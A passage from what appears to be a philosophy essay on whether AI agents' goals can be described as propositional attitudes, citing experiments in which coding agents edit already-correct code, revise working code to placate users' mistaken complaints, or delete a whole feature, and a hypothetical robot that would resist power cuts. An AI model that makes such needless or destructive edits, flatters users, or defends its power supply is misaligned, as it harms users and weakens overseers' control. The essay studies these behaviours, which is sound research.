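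### When the result already holds

If an agent wants *p* to be true, making *p* true in advance should leave it with nothing to do. In *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) in effect ran this test on agents that repair software. For each of 200 real bug reports, they applied the correct repair to the code before the agents saw it. An agent that wanted the bug fixed, and checked whether it already was, should have left the code alone. Given only the bug report as a prompt, the agents made unnecessary changes in 35 to 65% of cases, not counting changes to comments, documentation and tests.

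In a second set of 150 tasks, the researchers applied a weaker model's faulty repair, so the agents did need to change the code. The table gives the share of tasks in which two of the models edited the code.

| Instruction | Sonnet 4.6, bug fixed | Sonnet 4.6, faulty repair | GPT-5.4 mini, bug fixed | GPT-5.4 mini, faulty repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 35.0% | 29.3% | 39.5% | 22.7% |
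| Edit the code to fix the bug | 43.5% | – | 63.5% | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it | 34.5% | – | 52.5% | – |
| Reproduce the bug, then fix it or leave the code alone | 19.5% | 18.7% | 11.5% | 6.4% |

The agents did not edit the faulty repairs far more often than the correct ones, as they would have if they had wanted a working program and could recognise one. Permission to leave the code alone reduced both unnecessary and necessary edits, so in these two conditions it seems to have made the models less ready to edit without making them better at judging when an edit was needed. On ordinary bugs that nobody had tried to fix, both models solved at least as many with this permission as without it. The models can evidently respond to whether a program is broken, at least when it is broken in the way the report describes.

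Some of these failures probably come from false beliefs. An agent that sees an earlier repair may believe it worked, and an agent that never runs the program may believe the bug is still there. When the researchers removed the project's history and made the agents set up the software themselves, Sonnet 4.6 left correct code alone in 50% of cases, down from 65%. A failure to stop shows that *p* is not the goal only if the agent knows *p* is true.

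Gloaguen and colleagues report cases that come closer to meeting this condition. They reviewed Sonnet 4.6's transcripts and found that the agent often changed the code even after recognising that the issue was resolved. The evidence is imperfect because another language model, GPT-5.4, did most of the sorting, and about a fifth of the behaviours it identified did not match the human labels. But if the finding is right, the proposition that the bug is fixed doesn't describe what drove those edits. The agent might have wanted to submit a change, since most of its training tasks probably required one, or the bug report might have triggered editing without any such aim.

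Other experiments point to triggers of that sort. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), agents edited working code after 56 to 80% of users' mistaken complaints about it, depending on the model. The range fell to 23 to 50% when the agents recorded their own claims separately beforehand. A desire to please the user would also explain the edits, so it would help to know whether the agents still made them when an edit would visibly annoy the user.

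*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) asked agents to review and fix five proposed changes to a program, all of which were already correct. Agents that used Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs. Those that used Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 runs and deleted the whole feature in the other 5. When an automatic checker first reported that there was nothing to correct, every agent left the code alone. The agents may have wanted correct code and learned from the checker that they had it, or they may have wanted a clean report from the checker. Testing them with a checker that wrongly passes a faulty program would help distinguish these explanations, provided the agents could discover the fault some other way.

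This test is also useful for simpler agents. In *CoinRun*, the trained agent sometimes reached the right-hand end of a level and kept jumping against the wall, with the coin visible behind it. "It moves right" describes this agent better than "It wants to be at the end of the level", because being there didn't stop it. Training levels had ended at that point, so the agent had never needed to learn what to do afterwards.

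Stopping doesn't show that the agent wanted *p*, because the light-follower would also stop if someone put it beside the lamp. And an agent that continues may want to be the one that brought *p* about, like a robot whose goal is to have delivered Sam's coffee itself.

### Editing the target

An engineer with access to a robot's activations could change what the robot represents instead of changing the warehouse. But as with the cheese in the maze network, moving the represented position of the dock might change only the robot's belief about where the dock is. Making the robot register a full battery would stop the trip, but it too would create a false belief.

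A better candidate for the goal would be a state that works like the thermostat's dial. Suppose the engineer finds a state in the charge-seeker that normally corresponds to 100% and sets it to 50%. If the robot then leaves the dock at 50%, while still registering its charge and the dock's position correctly, the state behaves like a target. No such edit should exist for the light-follower, because no charge level makes it leave.

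This is the most direct test, but a negative result is weak evidence. Arghal and colleagues could redirect their agent only by replacing activations in all layers at once, so an edit in one place may fail because the network stores the same information elsewhere. A large edit can change beliefs and goals together, so the engineer needs to show that the robot's beliefs stayed the same. For a language model, that means checking much more than a battery reading and a position.

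### Stretching the notion of an attitude

Propositionalists can accept all of these results and still deny that they threaten the general approach. Chalmers already allows that terms such as "belief" and "desire" may need refining for AI systems. His generalized propositional attitudes include states that no sentence captures well, such as a mouse's map-like representation of places. Including the map seems harmless because it can still be accurate or inaccurate, and may even improve on a method that forces every such state into a sentence.

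He also extends the term to attitudes whose objects aren't propositions. He suggests that intention can be an attitude to an action, and worship an attitude to an object. He concedes that calling these propositional is "perhaps a stretch", but finds no obviously better name. On this usage, the light-follower's liking for the lamp is a generalized propositional attitude, and a thought log could include it.

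The reply works if the log allows entries like "Likes: the lamp", which would describe the light-follower well without specifying when it will be finished. But widening the definition doesn't change the methods that produce the entries, and a method that can output only desires will still output that the robot wants to be charged. Someone assessing whether the robot is safe near a stairwell would then check that the dock was far from the stairs, and not consider where people might carry the lamp.

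### When a rough description is good enough

Chalmers also describes himself as an explanatory pluralist, meaning that he thinks the same thing typically has several good explanations. He accepts that an account of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than an account of its attitudes. But the account of its attitudes may still be easier for people to understand, give reasons for what the system does, and show patterns that would be hard to see in a list of calculations.

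This seems right about the charge-seeker. "It wants to be charged" explains in five words why it takes the dock, the cable or a new route, while a complete description of its calculations might be as long as a book. It is less clear that pluralism helps with the light-follower. Two explanations can both be good if they are compatible, as a chemical and a nutritional account of a meal are. But if the robot's battery is full, "it wants to be charged" predicts that it will stay at work and "it likes the lamp" predicts that it won't, so at most one of them is right about what it will do.

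A more modest defence is that a rough proposition may predict well enough. If the lamp is on the dock and the battery is low on 999 of 1,000 trips, "it wants to be charged" will correctly predict at least 999 of them. That is accurate enough for deciding how many docks to buy. A safety assessment usually has to cover the remaining trip as well, and other people may be able to influence how often such trips occur. For example, a thief who knows about the lamp could lead the robot out of the building with a blue torch.

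The rough description can also make an agent seem more dangerous than it is. An agent that wants to be charged has a reason to stop people from cutting the power, to look for spare batteries and to find a way round a locked door. If the light-follower merely approaches whatever blue light it can see, it has no reason to do any of this, and precautions against it defending its power supply would be wasted. A robot that always prefers more charge will seem safer than it is if we report that it wants its battery to be at 80%, because people will expect it to stop seeking charge at that level.

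It is therefore worth checking how often the exceptions occur before relying on the description. For a coding agent, "it wants the bug to be fixed" works as long as the bug is there. Gloaguen and colleagues cite research in which up to 49% of bug reports were duplicates, which can leave an agent working on a bug somebody has already fixed.
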